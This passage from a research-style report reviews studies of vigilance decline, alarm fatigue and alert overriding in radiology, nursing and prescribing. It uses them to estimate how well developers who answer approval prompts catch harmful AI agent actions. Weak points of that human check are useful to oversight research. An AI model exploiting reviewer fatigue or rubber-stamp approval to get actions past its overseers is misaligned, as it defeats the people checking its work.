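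A remedy can fail even when the problem is real, and at 30 of the centres the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect. But the result was the same at the 16 centres that concealed the first decision. The researchers also looked directly for a decline by comparing cases at different positions in the batch. Individual readers were about as likely to detect a cancer in the fortieth case as in the first (odds ratio 0.987, interval 0.929 to 1.048). A small decline remains possible, because if a reader caught 80% of cancers at the start, the lower end of that interval would mean catching about 74% by the fortieth case.

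The recall rate did fall, from 6.4% for the first case in a batch to 4.6% for the fortieth. Readers sent fewer healthy women for further tests, with no measurable drop in cancer detection.

### Longer sessions

A batch of 40 takes only 20 to 30 minutes, but many readers went through several in a row. In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) used the trial's data to follow readers through as many as 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. For most readers, that was over two hours of work. The researchers also included 2,046 cancers found through symptoms within three years of screening. Some of these had grown since the screening, but readers had missed others, so the researchers could estimate the share of cancers caught as well as the number.

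They found no significant fall in either measure. Discriminability held steady, but readers' criterion for recalling a woman became stricter. They recalled 4.66% of women at the start of a session, 3.69% by the hundredth case and 3.24% by the two-hundredth. The average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55. The order of the women can't explain these changes, because readers who went through the same batch in opposite directions both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went.

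These results do not rule out a decline. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases, with an interval from 0.994 to 1.0008. Over 100 cases, this compounds to a fall of about 4% in the odds, with an interval from an 11% fall to a 2% rise. Over 200 cases, the estimate is an 8% fall, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

The estimate for 100 cases is close to a result from Norway in the same paper. Among 148 radiologists reading mammograms from 610,104 women, cancer detection fell by a statistically significant 5% over the first 100 cases, and false-positive recalls fell by 19%. For every 1,000 women, radiologists found 0.2 fewer cancers and recalled ten fewer healthy women, which is 50 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. The Norwegian data are observational, so the declines may have other explanations: radiologists may have set difficult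 cases aside for later, or women at higher risk may have come early in the batches. Still, the two countries' estimates are similar, even though one result is described as "no decline" and the other as "a significant decline".

English readers could also take a break when their attention slipped, so the sessions that reached 200 cases may be those in which the reader still felt alert. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues repeated the analysis for sessions of similar length and found the same pattern. This check addresses differences between readers who prefer long sessions and those who prefer short ones, but it can't show what would happen to people who have to keep going when they want to stop.

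In a study of 22 baggage screeners at an international airport, one group worked for 20 minutes and another worked for up to 60, taking breaks when they chose. Both groups caught about the same share of simulated weapons. Detection declined over time when bags arrived at a high rate, but showed little sign of declining at low or medium rates. A study by other researchers found no decline among 16 radar operators who watched live air traffic mixed with simulated signals.

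### Test sets and tired readers

Radiologists do get worse in some experiments. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2014) re-analysed older studies in which qualified readers judged sets of images with far more abnormalities than they would see at work. The table gives the estimated change over one sitting, in percentage points.

| Images | Cases per sitting | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
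| Mammograms | 27 | +15 | −8 |
| Mammograms | 50 | −7 (not significant) | −7 (not significant) |
| Bone X-rays | 60 | −1 (not significant) | −27 |
| Chest X-rays | 100 | −8 | −5 (not significant) |
| Chest CT scans | 100 | −41 | Fell |

The false-alarm rate fell in every set, as it did in English and Norwegian practice. The 41-point drop in the catch rate for CT scans was exceptional, and it can't be explained by readers learning that nodules were rare, because half of those scans contained them. But the images scrolled past at a fixed speed, so a tiring reader couldn't slow down. The order of the cases may also have exaggerated the drop. All the studies except the one with bone X-rays used only a few different orders, so harder nodules may have tended to come late.

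The bone X-ray study, by Elizabeth Krupinski and colleagues, also tested the effect of a day's work by having radiologists and trainees judge the X-rays either before any clinical reading or after a day of it. Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues report in *The time course of cancer detection performance* that accuracy was lower after work. Krupinski measured accuracy as the chance that a reader finds a randomly chosen fracture more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal bone. Requiring stronger evidence before calling something a fracture doesn't by itself change that chance, so the readers had become worse at telling fractures from normal bones. The set of X-rays was fixed, so a different mix of patients can't explain the drop. However, the readers knew they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on their answers.

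Hospital records are harder to interpret. *Does time of day influence cancer detection and recall rates* (2017) found that detection was lowest for mammograms read between 1 a.m. and 9 a.m., and recall was lowest between 5 p.m. and 1 a.m. The detection rate is the number of cancers found per woman screened, so it falls when readers miss more cancers, but also when fewer of the women have cancer. Women whose mammograms are read at night may differ from the rest, and the people reading them may also be different.

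The time of day is also a poor measure of fatigue, since a radiologist working at 3 p.m. may have started at eight or at two. One study found a stronger time-of-day effect among junior radiologists, but MDedge, a medical news site, notes that the researchers couldn't tell how long each person had been on shift.

Comparing busy days with quieter ones has the same problem with case mix, because whatever makes a hospital busy may also make its cases harder. In a much-cited example, a radiologist made a critical misdiagnosis after interpreting 162 cases in a day, when about 50 is typical. A single mistake can't show that the workload caused it. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues expect their findings to extend to pathologists who set their own pace, but they studied only mammogram readers.

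### The claimed fall from 78% to 66%

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) gives a more precise figure. They designed a system that assigns each case to an AI model or a human expert, taking into account how many cases the expert has already done, and tested it with simulated experts. To check their fatigue curve against real people, they cite a study in which radiologists' "recall" (the catch rate, not the share of women called back) fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive film readings.

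The study they cite, Cowley and Gale's *Time-of-day effects on mammographic film reading performance* (1997), used results from a national self-assessment scheme in which British radiologists read test films. About a third of the 120 cases were malignant, a base rate nearly 40 times that of the English trial. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe the result as a trend towards more missed cancers and fewer false alarms. In their abstract, Cowley and Gale report that performance declined after 70 or 80 minutes, but they give neither percentage there.

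Zhang and colleagues also applied the fall in the catch rate to every image, including those that showed no disease. In a set with 40 malignant cases out of 120, a 12-point fall in the catch rate means about five more missed cancers. If the false alarm rate among the other 80 cases fell by six points, the reader would get about five more of them right, and overall accuracy wouldn't change. The 78% and 66% therefore shouldn't be used in a calculation as the effect of fatigue on radiologists at work, and they are even less relevant to people who approve commands.

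### Which declines to expect in approval work

The low-prevalence effect has appeared in both novices and trained professionals, so anyone who reviews rare bad actions should expect it. Outside the laboratory, the best-supported effect of time on task is a stricter criterion, meaning that reviewers need more evidence before they flag something. Among accredited mammogram readers who set their own pace, this reduced detection by perhaps 5% over 100 cases, which would lower a starting catch rate of 80% to about 76%. Larger losses are more plausible when people can't control the pace, as with the CT scans and the busiest baggage screening, or when they have already done a day's work.

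Approval reviewers usually set their own pace, but the same shift in criterion could do more harm in their work. Mammogram readers in England recall more than four women in 100, although fewer than one in 100 has a detected cancer. They act on weak suspicions, and when they start to require stronger evidence, they mostly give up the weak ones. A developer who blocks only the most alarming commands acts on fewer weak suspicions, so the same shift could lead them to approve commands they have stronger reasons to suspect.

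The fresh developer from the earlier example has a d′ of 2.49. If they wrongly block 5% of good actions and reduce that to 4% by requiring stronger evidence before blocking, their catch rate falls from 80% to 77%. If they start at 1% and move to 0.8%, it falls from about 57% to 53%. The catch rate falls by a similar amount in both cases, but the first change spares 100 good actions in every 10,000 and the second spares only 20.

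## What ignored hospital alarms show

Baggage screeners and mammogram readers look at every item and decide which ones deserve attention. In hospitals, a monitor makes that first selection by sounding an alarm, and a nurse then decides whether the alarm needs a response. Approval prompts work the same way when a program selects the actions that a person must review. The great majority of hospital alarms require no action.

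Alarm fatigue occurs when people exposed to many alarms that need no action respond to alarms more slowly or less often. Nurses may respond less because the alarms tire them out, as the name suggests, but also because they have learned, correctly, that most alarms don't matter. Someone pricing approval prompts needs to know which explanation is right, because reducing the number of prompts helps most if reviewers are tired, while making each prompt more reliable helps most if they have stopped believing the prompts.

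### How a monitor raises an alarm

A bedside monitor in intensive care tracks the heart's electrical activity, breathing, blood pressure and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement stays outside set limits for a few seconds, when its software detects an abnormal heart rhythm, or when a sensor stops giving a usable signal.

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The monitors of 461 patients produced 2,558,760 alarms that month. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The hospital had set its monitors to sound only for the types of alarm it considered important, yet there were still 187 audible alarms per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

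Many alarms came from limits that didn't suit the patient. One patient with atrial fibrillation, a persistently irregular heartbeat, had a heart rate of about 130 to 135, and the standard upper limit was 130. The monitor issued 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm and 15,433 for the high heart rate. Alarms of all kinds averaged 211 an hour over the patient's six days in the unit. A nurse could have raised the limit and silenced the rhythm alarm, but nobody did.

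Signals also overlap. The same monitor can measure heart rate from the electrodes, the oxygen sensor and a line in an artery, and each measurement has its own alarm.

Movement produces artefact, a signal not caused by the patient's condition. Brushing your teeth can shake the electrodes and produce a trace that looks like ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. In one example from Drew and colleagues, six of the seven available heart traces showed the false rhythm and the seventh showed a normal heartbeat. The bedside screen usually displays only two traces, and the normal one wasn't among them.

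Four nurse researchers checked 12,671 alarms that signaled six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose heartbeats registered weakly on most electrodes, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others were too. The share of false alarms ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow rhythm.

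Even a correct alarm may need no action. The researchers confirmed 502 of the 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms, but 334 of those came from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode automatically. Of the other 168, only 12 were for episodes lasting 30 seconds or longer, the length at which guidelines call for treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Without those 334 alarms, about one ventricular tachycardia alarm in 300 was for an episode that long.

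Later counts are similar. *Evaluation of the sensory environment in a large tertiary ICU* (2023) reports 600,452 monitor alarms in one intensive care unit over 31 days. Staff acted on 5% of them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit stopped within 30 seconds. Many would therefore have ended before a nurse could reach the baby.

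### Deaths after unanswered alarms

Some ignored alarms do matter. *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), an alert from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, describes 98 alarm-related incidents reported between January 2009 and June 2012. Eighty patients died, 13 permanently lost some bodily function, and five needed extra care or a longer stay. A US Food and Drug Administration database held reports of 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010.

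A rate can't be calculated from these figures. Hospitals report most such incidents voluntarily, and the Joint Commission warns that its database captures only a small proportion of them and shouldn't be used to judge how common they are. Hospitals are also probably more likely to report a death than a harmless missed alarm, so the 80 deaths among 98 incidents greatly overstate the danger of missing one alarm.

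Some of the incidents didn't involve people ignoring alarms. Staff had wrongly turned alarms off in 36, but the reports also cite missing or inadequate alarm systems (30), alarms that staff couldn't hear everywhere (25) and improper settings (21). An incident could have several causes. The alert calls alarm fatigue the most common contributing factor but gives no count for it.

Individual deaths also don't establish why staff failed to respond to alarms. In a 2010 case that Drew and colleagues describe, a monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and no one working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue. The nurses might have stopped noticing the sound, or they might have noticed it, dismissed it as another false alarm and forgotten it.

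### Timing nurses on video

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed nurses at work to find out whether needless alarms slow nurses' responses (Bonafide, Lin and colleagues, 2015, *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*). They placed up to six small cameras in each patient's room and recorded 36 nurses for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward.

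Reviewers used the video to classify each alarm. An alarm was valid if it correctly reflected the child's condition, and actionable if it was valid and led, or should have led, to treatment or a consultation. On the ward, 87% of the 266 heart-rate alarms were valid, but none was actionable. Of all alarms about a patient's condition, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

The researchers then timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

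| Unit | Non-actionable alarms in past two hours | Alarms timed | Half answered within | Three-quarters answered within | Modelled response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 8.0 min | 2.8 min |
| Intensive care | 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 17.8 min | 5.3 min |
| Intensive care | 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 28.4 min | 8.5 min |
| Ward | 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 17.8 min | 7.7 min |
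| Ward | 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 22.4 min | 11.5 min |
| Ward | 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 57.6 min | 15.6 min |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward from the quietest to the noisiest conditions. In the raw ward data, however, nurses answered half of the alarms from the noisiest patients within 8.3 minutes, sooner than for the quietest patients, but left a quarter of them for nearly an hour or more. The noisiest groups were small, and the researchers could not statistically distinguish them from the middle groups in either unit.

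The sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were or how ill the children were. Slow responses can also cause further alarms. If a nurse is busy with another child and can't fix a loose sensor, it keeps setting off the monitor. Needless alarms and slow responses would then occur together even if the alarms had no effect on the nurse.

The group's next study could adjust for more of this. It covered 100 patients, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video in one unit, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, the hospital's summary. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), a medical news report, gives the number of alarms as 11,745, of which 50 were actionable. This time, the number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Other circumstances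 did:

| Faster response | Minutes | Slower response | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Patient on the complex care service | 5.3 | Other patients | 11.1 |
| An earlier alarm needed intervention | 5.5 | No earlier alarm did | 10.7 |
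| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family present | 11.7 |

Responses also slowed slightly with each hour of the shift, but the average response time for the actionable alarms was under one minute.

The later result deserves more weight because the study was larger and accounted for several influences at once. It suggests that workload may explain part of the 2015 association, but it doesn't show that needless alarms are harmless. Only one alarm in 235 was actionable, so the nurses may have formed their opinion of the monitors long before filming began, and two more hours of needless alarms would have done little to change it.

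### Worn down or unconvinced

People become less willing to act on warnings after earlier ones have proved false. In his 1984 book *Cry Wolf*, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz treated this cry-wolf effect as a loss of credibility. Bonafide and colleagues note that in laboratory experiments, people quickly learn to ignore alarms or respond more slowly when many are false.

In 1995, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton described probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be real. If a quarter of alarms are real, they answer roughly a quarter.

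Both learning and exhaustion would make nurses respond less after many false alarms. Their predictions differ when the number of alarms and their reliability change separately:

| Change | If alarms wear nurses down | If nurses learn how reliable alarms are |
|---|---|---|
| One patient's monitor gives many false alarms | Slower response to all patients | Slower response mainly to that patient |
| Real and false alarms both fall by half | Faster response | Little change |
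| The total stays the same but more alarms are real | Little change | Faster response |
| The nurse comes back after a day off | Faster response at first | Little change |
| A usually reliable alarm sounds after a noisy morning | Slower response | Fast response |

A fair test would have to keep the nurses' other work the same, since fewer alarms also leave them more time. The 2015 study counted needless alarms only from the patient whose next alarm it timed, so it can't distinguish a nurse who had become tired of alarms in general from one who had become suspicious of that child's monitor.

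The 2017 results fit learning better. Nurses responded quickly to lethal-rhythm alarms and to patients who had recently needed help, and more slowly when a relative was there to notice trouble. Bonafide's group theorised that nurses judge how likely an alarm is to be real before deciding whether to go immediately. The gradual slowing over a shift fits fatigue, though other tasks may also build up. Experienced nurses may be slower because they have learned more about alarms or because years of noise have worn them down.

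Nurses' explanations also suggest that they use judgment when they ignore alarms. In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses and recorded 207 responses to alarms. When nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they decided not to investigate 67% of the time, most often because something about the situation reassured them, such as a medical team already being with the patient. But people may describe their reasons as more deliberate than they were, and nurses can't give a reason for ignoring an alarm they have stopped noticing.

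Other evidence is weaker. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (2024) cites research in which fatigue increased as the share of false alarms rose from 30% to 70%. Either explanation could account for that if the total number of alarms also rose. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a survey of 70 nurses in Germany, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly different fatigue from those who worked fewer. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that exposure alone wears nurses down, but a survey this small could easily miss a moderate difference, and it measured reported fatigue, not how nurses responded to alarms.

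### When ignoring an alarm is sensible

At 187 audible alarms per bed per day, spending two minutes on each would take more than six hours a day per patient. A nurse with two patients would spend about half of every shift answering alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a recent review, points out that alarms from different patients can also sound at once, forcing the nurse to choose between them.

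An immediate response is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the alarm is actionable, L is the harm that a prompt response would prevent if it is, and c is the cost of responding, including the care that other patients miss. If 1% of alarms are actionable and each response takes two minutes, the average harm prevented must be worth at least 200 minutes of a nurse's time. Preventing a cardiac arrest is worth far more than that. Arriving five minutes sooner to adjust a child's oxygen mask may not be.

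Ignoring an alarm is therefore not an error when p is low enough, even if the alarm turns out to be real. In signal detection terms, the nurse has adopted a stricter criterion because the base rate is low.

Probability matching is harder to defend. Suppose 100 alarms sound identical, ten are real, each response takes two minutes, and each missed real alarm does harm equal to an hour of nursing time. Answering all of them takes 200 minutes, and ignoring them all does harm equal to 600. A nurse who matches probabilities answers ten at random, which takes 20 minutes, and on average catches one real alarm and misses nine, for a total loss of 560 minutes. When alarms are indistinguishable, the best policy is to answer all of them or none, depending on the stakes.

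Nurses can usually tell alarms apart to some extent. If they use the type of alarm and what they know about the patient to choose which ten to answer, they might catch eight or nine of the real ones. They would still be answering only 10% of alarms, so their response rate alone is as poor a measure of their catch rate as a 97% approval rate is of a developer's.

A developer who sees only "Allow this action?" has no clues comparable to the type of alarm or the state of the patient. A nurse who doubts an alarm can keep working, so disregard appears in the data as a slow response. The developer usually has to answer before the agent continues, so disregard would appear as a fast click on "allow".

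Learning can also leave people badly prepared when conditions change. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) describe a submarine technician who receives security alerts from an AI system, many of them about faults that the crew can't fix at sea. The technician comes to see the display as noise. Conklin and colleagues call that belief rational after so many false alerts, but catastrophic when a real intrusion occurs. They don't measure how often that happens.

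### The catch rate for alarms that matter

Most of this research measures how many alarms occur, how quickly nurses respond or how tired of alarms they feel. It rarely measures the share of real emergencies that nurses catch in time, or whether that share falls as needless alarms increase. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) says that evidence is lacking on how strongly alarm load is linked to alarm fatigue, and that researchers don't agree on how to measure the fatigue.

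Bonafide's 2015 study and Drew's counts don't establish that false alarms measurably slow responses to true events, though Conklin and colleagues cite them as evidence for this. Drew's counts and accuracy checks don't measure how quickly anyone responded. Bonafide timed alarms of potentially critical types, but few of the alarms about patients' conditions in that study were actionable, and a nurse who takes 15 minutes to check on a healthy child does no harm by the delay.

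The average response time of under one minute for actionable alarms in 2017 is closer to a catch rate. The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia takes it as a sign that nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. However, the average comes from at most 50 alarms and doesn't show how many went unanswered for a dangerous length of time. The classification may also have favoured fast responses. Under the 2015 study's definition, an alarm that led to treatment was actionable, so a brief drop in oxygen counts if a nurse arrives in time to treat it, but reviewers may decide that the same drop needed no action if the child recovers before anyone comes.

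Real emergencies are so rare that settling the question with video would take much more filming. The 2017 study recorded one actionable alarm for every 11 hours of video. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80%, researchers would need about 200 actionable alarms in quiet periods and another 200 in noisy ones. At one alarm every 11 hours, that would take around 4,400 hours of video, eight times as much as the study collected.

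Researchers can simulate emergencies instead of waiting for real ones. AHRQ PSNet's *Observing sources of system resilience using in situ alarm simulations* (2023), a summary on a US government patient-safety site, describes a study in which researchers simulated alarms for critically low oxygen on working children's wards. They found several ways a ward could make up for one nurse's missed alarm, including a second notification and help from colleagues. The ward as a whole can therefore catch a larger share of alarms than the nurse who first receives them. A developer working alone has no such backup unless the employer provides it.

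## What overridden drug-interaction alerts show

A drug alert is more like an approval prompt than a bedside monitor alarm is, because it interrupts the doctor and usually requires an answer. But the doctor is defending an order they have just written, while a developer is judging an action that an AI system has proposed.

Doctors override most drug-interaction alerts, dismissing the warning and going ahead. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, but researchers define it in different ways. Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, quote a definition in which doctors gradually stop responding to one type of alert after seeing it repeatedly. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, describe a mental state that comes from too many alerts using up time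 and energy. The two definitions call for different evidence, because a doctor could be overwhelmed by one morning's alerts without having gradually stopped responding to any type of alert.

### What the prescriber sees

When a doctor enters an order, the software checks the new drug against the patient's other medicines, using a database of interacting pairs. If it finds a match, it opens an alert window over the order. The doctoral thesis *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Van der Sijs, 2009) shows the window used at a university hospital in Rotterdam. In the example, a doctor orders the painkiller diclofenac for a patient who already takes carvedilol for high blood pressure and the antidepressant paroxetine. The window lists the current drugs, describes the risk and recommends a response. The doctor can cancel the new order, stop the old drug, or override the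 alert and confirm the order.

Diclofenac interacts with both of the patient's drugs, carvedilol and paroxetine. After the doctor overrides the carvedilol warning, the paroxetine warning appears in the same place in the same window.

*Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* (Chou, Boyce and colleagues, 2021) reports that most drug-interaction alert systems check little more than whether the two drugs occur together. They leave out most of what a doctor would use to judge whether the combination is dangerous for a particular patient, such as the dose or a recent blood test. Doctors also receive many other alerts. In *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* (2026), a trial that used alerts to enrol patients, doctors who received an enrolment alert saw a median of 28 unrelated alerts on the same day.

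### How often prescribers override

In the studies that van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed in 2006, doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts, except those for serious overdoses, of which they overrode 27%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) found a similar range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020, or 92%.

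Doctors cancel orders less often after interaction alerts than after most other kinds. In *Drug safety alert generation and overriding in a large Dutch university medical centre* (van der Sijs, Mulder and colleagues, 2009), doctors cancelled the order after 20% of warnings about duplicate drugs, 11% of overdose warnings and 2% of interaction warnings. Twenty different interactions accounted for 76% of the interaction overrides.

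### Which overrides were mistakes

An override rate, like the 97% approval rate in Claude Code, doesn't show how many of the decisions were wrong. To find out, researchers ask pharmacists or doctors to read the patient's chart and judge whether the prescriber should have changed or cancelled the order.

Reviewers' judgments of whether overrides were appropriate vary widely between studies. In one early study of primary care, reviewers agreed with 95.6% of decisions to override a valid alert. In the studies that Poly and colleagues tabulate, the share of overrides of interaction alerts that reviewers considered appropriate ranges from 0% to 84%.

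These judgments set an upper limit on the catch rate, which here means the share of alerts deserving a change of order that got one. Edrees and colleagues (2020), whose results Chou and colleagues summarise, studied high-priority interaction alerts at a large American health system. Prescribers overrode 87.3% of them, and reviewers considered 45.4% of those overrides appropriate. So out of 100 alerts, prescribers accepted about 13 and wrongly overrode about 48. If every acceptance was correct, they caught 13 of the 61 alerts that deserved a change, or 21%. The table applies the same calculation to four studies from Poly's review.

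| Setting | Interaction alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Highest possible catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient practices, 2009–2011 | 60.2% | 12.0% | 43% |
| Teaching hospital, 2009–2011 | 60.0% | 68.2% | 68% |
| Teaching hospital, 2009–2012 | 68.2% | 62.0% | 55% |
| Intensive care, 2016–2017 | 91.9% | 82.0% | 33% |
| Large health system, high-priority alerts only | 87.3% | 45.4% | 21% |

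The override rate is a poor guide to how many overrides reviewers approved of. Prescribers in the first two rows overrode the same share of alerts, but reviewers approved of 12% of the overrides in one study and 68% in the other. Reviewers within each study mostly agreed with one another, so careless reviewing probably didn't cause the gap. The studies may have covered different alerts or used different standards for a good override. None of these figures include dangerous orders that set off no alert.

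Reviewers often accept "will monitor" as a good reason to override an alert, which may be too generous. Prescribers in Medina gave this reason most often, for 33% of overrides. When van der Sijs asked doctors in Rotterdam what they would monitor, several named the wrong thing, such as kidney function when the danger was a sudden drop in blood pressure. Half said they would order an ECG after overriding a warning about heart rhythm, though earlier research at the hospital had found that doctors rarely did so. Reviewers who trust the stated reason will therefore count some mistakes as sound decisions.

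### Harm after an override

Few overrides lead to detected harm. In three studies from the 2006 review, patients had an adverse event after 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of overridden alerts. Two of the research teams also checked whether accepting the alert would have prevented the event. It would have done so for 0.8% of overrides in one study and for none in the other, which covered drug allergies.

Inappropriate overrides appear riskier. Edrees and colleagues found adverse events after 9.4% of them, compared with 4.3% of appropriate ones. If the override caused the whole difference, that would be one extra adverse event per 20 or so inappropriate overrides, or two to three per 100 high-priority alerts. The true number is probably lower, because patients with complicated treatment may be more likely both to receive a questionable prescription and to have a bad reaction.

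Poly and colleagues list five studies in which inappropriate overrides increased adverse events. In one of them, the allergy study, none of the events was preventable, so the five studies agree less strongly than they appear to.

When an override contributes to harm, it is seldom the only cause. *Errors related to alert fatigue* (van der Sijs, 2016) lists confusing software, gaps in the prescriber's knowledge and the expectation that a pharmacist will catch any mistake among the other contributing factors. The hospital figures are a poor basis for pricing a missed AI action because a pharmacist often checks a prescription before the patient takes the drug, while an AI's command usually runs as soon as a reviewer approves it.

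### More reminders, lower acceptance

The most detailed test of alert volume is *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017). It covers three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians (93 doctors and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of health centres in and around New York City. The software had shown them 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug alerts.

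The reminders recommended something extra, such as a flu vaccine or a cholesterol test, and usually appeared when the clinician opened a patient's record. The drug alerts warned of interactions and allergies. Clinicians accepted roughly a fifth of the reminders but under 1% of the drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues looked for two kinds of alert fatigue. If clinicians were overloaded, those with more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share of their alerts. If they were becoming desensitised, they should accept a new reminder less often as the months passed. The table shows how acceptance changed with each measure of load, adjusted for the others. A ratio of 0.70 means 30% lower acceptance, and 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

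| Difference between clinicians | Acceptance of reminders | Acceptance of drug alerts |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 (0.60–0.82) | 1.49 (1.03–2.17) |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 (1.39–2.64) | 1.39 (0.44–4.39) |
| Repeats make up five points more of the total | 0.90 (0.86–0.95) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 (1.00–1.02) | 1.00 (0.97–1.04) |

The 30% figure applies to reminders, not drug alerts. Clinicians who received more drug alerts did not accept a significantly smaller share of them. That result doesn't rule out an effect of alert volume, because acceptance was already so low that it could hardly fall further, and the confidence interval includes both a halving and a quadrupling of acceptance.

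The 30% is also a relative drop, so it compounds. Suppose a clinician sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them.

| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 60 |
| 4 | 14% | 56 |
| 5 | 9.8% | 49 |
| 6 | 6.9% | 41 |

On these figures, doubling the reminders would reduce the total number accepted by almost a third. Acceptance after three extra reminders would be 6.9%, with a range of 4% to 11% across the confidence interval.

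The calculation assumes that adding reminders causes the drop, but the study can't establish this because it compared clinicians with one another, not the same clinicians with different numbers of reminders. The drop could also come from limited time rather than reduced attention, since accepting a reminder takes work and a visit may have time for only so many extra tasks. If clinicians always accepted 60 reminders per 100 visits, going from three reminders per visit to four would lower the acceptance rate from 20% to 15%, a relative drop of 25%, which is within the confidence interval. A developer answering approval prompts doesn't face this limit, because blocking one command doesn't prevent them from blocking another.

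Clinicians with more patients or more visits in a year accepted about the same share of reminders and drug alerts as those with fewer. But an annual total is a crude measure of load, because a clinician who works two busy days a week can see fewer patients in a year than one who works five calm days. The study had no data on time pressure or interruptions.

Repetition mattered more. About 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts were repeats, meaning the same clinician had already seen the alert for the same patient that year. (The paper's abstract swaps these two figures.) When clinicians had overridden a drug alert the first time, they overrode 99.9% of the repeats, presumably because they had already decided that the patient could take both drugs.

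### Do prescribers wear down?

Ancker and colleagues tracked how 46 clinicians responded to six reminders from the month they were introduced. If people become desensitised, acceptance should be highest at first and then decline. Only the reminder for flu vaccination in patients over 65 followed that pattern, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly, while the remaining three showed no clear trend.

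Another experiment did find a decline. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) tracked 178 doctors for 36 weeks as they received alerts about referring patients to a clinical trial. Their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%.

Ancker and colleagues cite the rate of this decline as 2.7% a week, but Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives 2.7% every two weeks. The slower rate must be right, because 18 successive two-week drops of 2.7% take 50% down to about 31%, within the 30% to 40% that Embi and Leonard report for the end of the study. Thirty-six weekly drops would take it below 19%.

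According to Fierce Healthcare, there were 907 of these alerts, or about five per doctor in 36 weeks, which seems too few to exhaust anyone. The doctors may have learned that the alert was rarely worth their time, or may have already approached the patients most likely to join. Health Data Management reports in *Study: Clinical Trial Alerts in EHRs Have Limitations* that referrals fell faster than responses, which would fit a shrinking pool of willing patients. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to receive the alerts, but they measured the decline by comparing earlier weeks with later ones, so anything else that changed over those months could have contributed.

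The two studies don't really contradict each other. The clinicians in Ancker's study typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying much attention to reminders in general before the six new ones arrived. A study of new alerts among people who already see thousands of old ones could miss that loss of attention entirely.

### Busier systems and higher override rates

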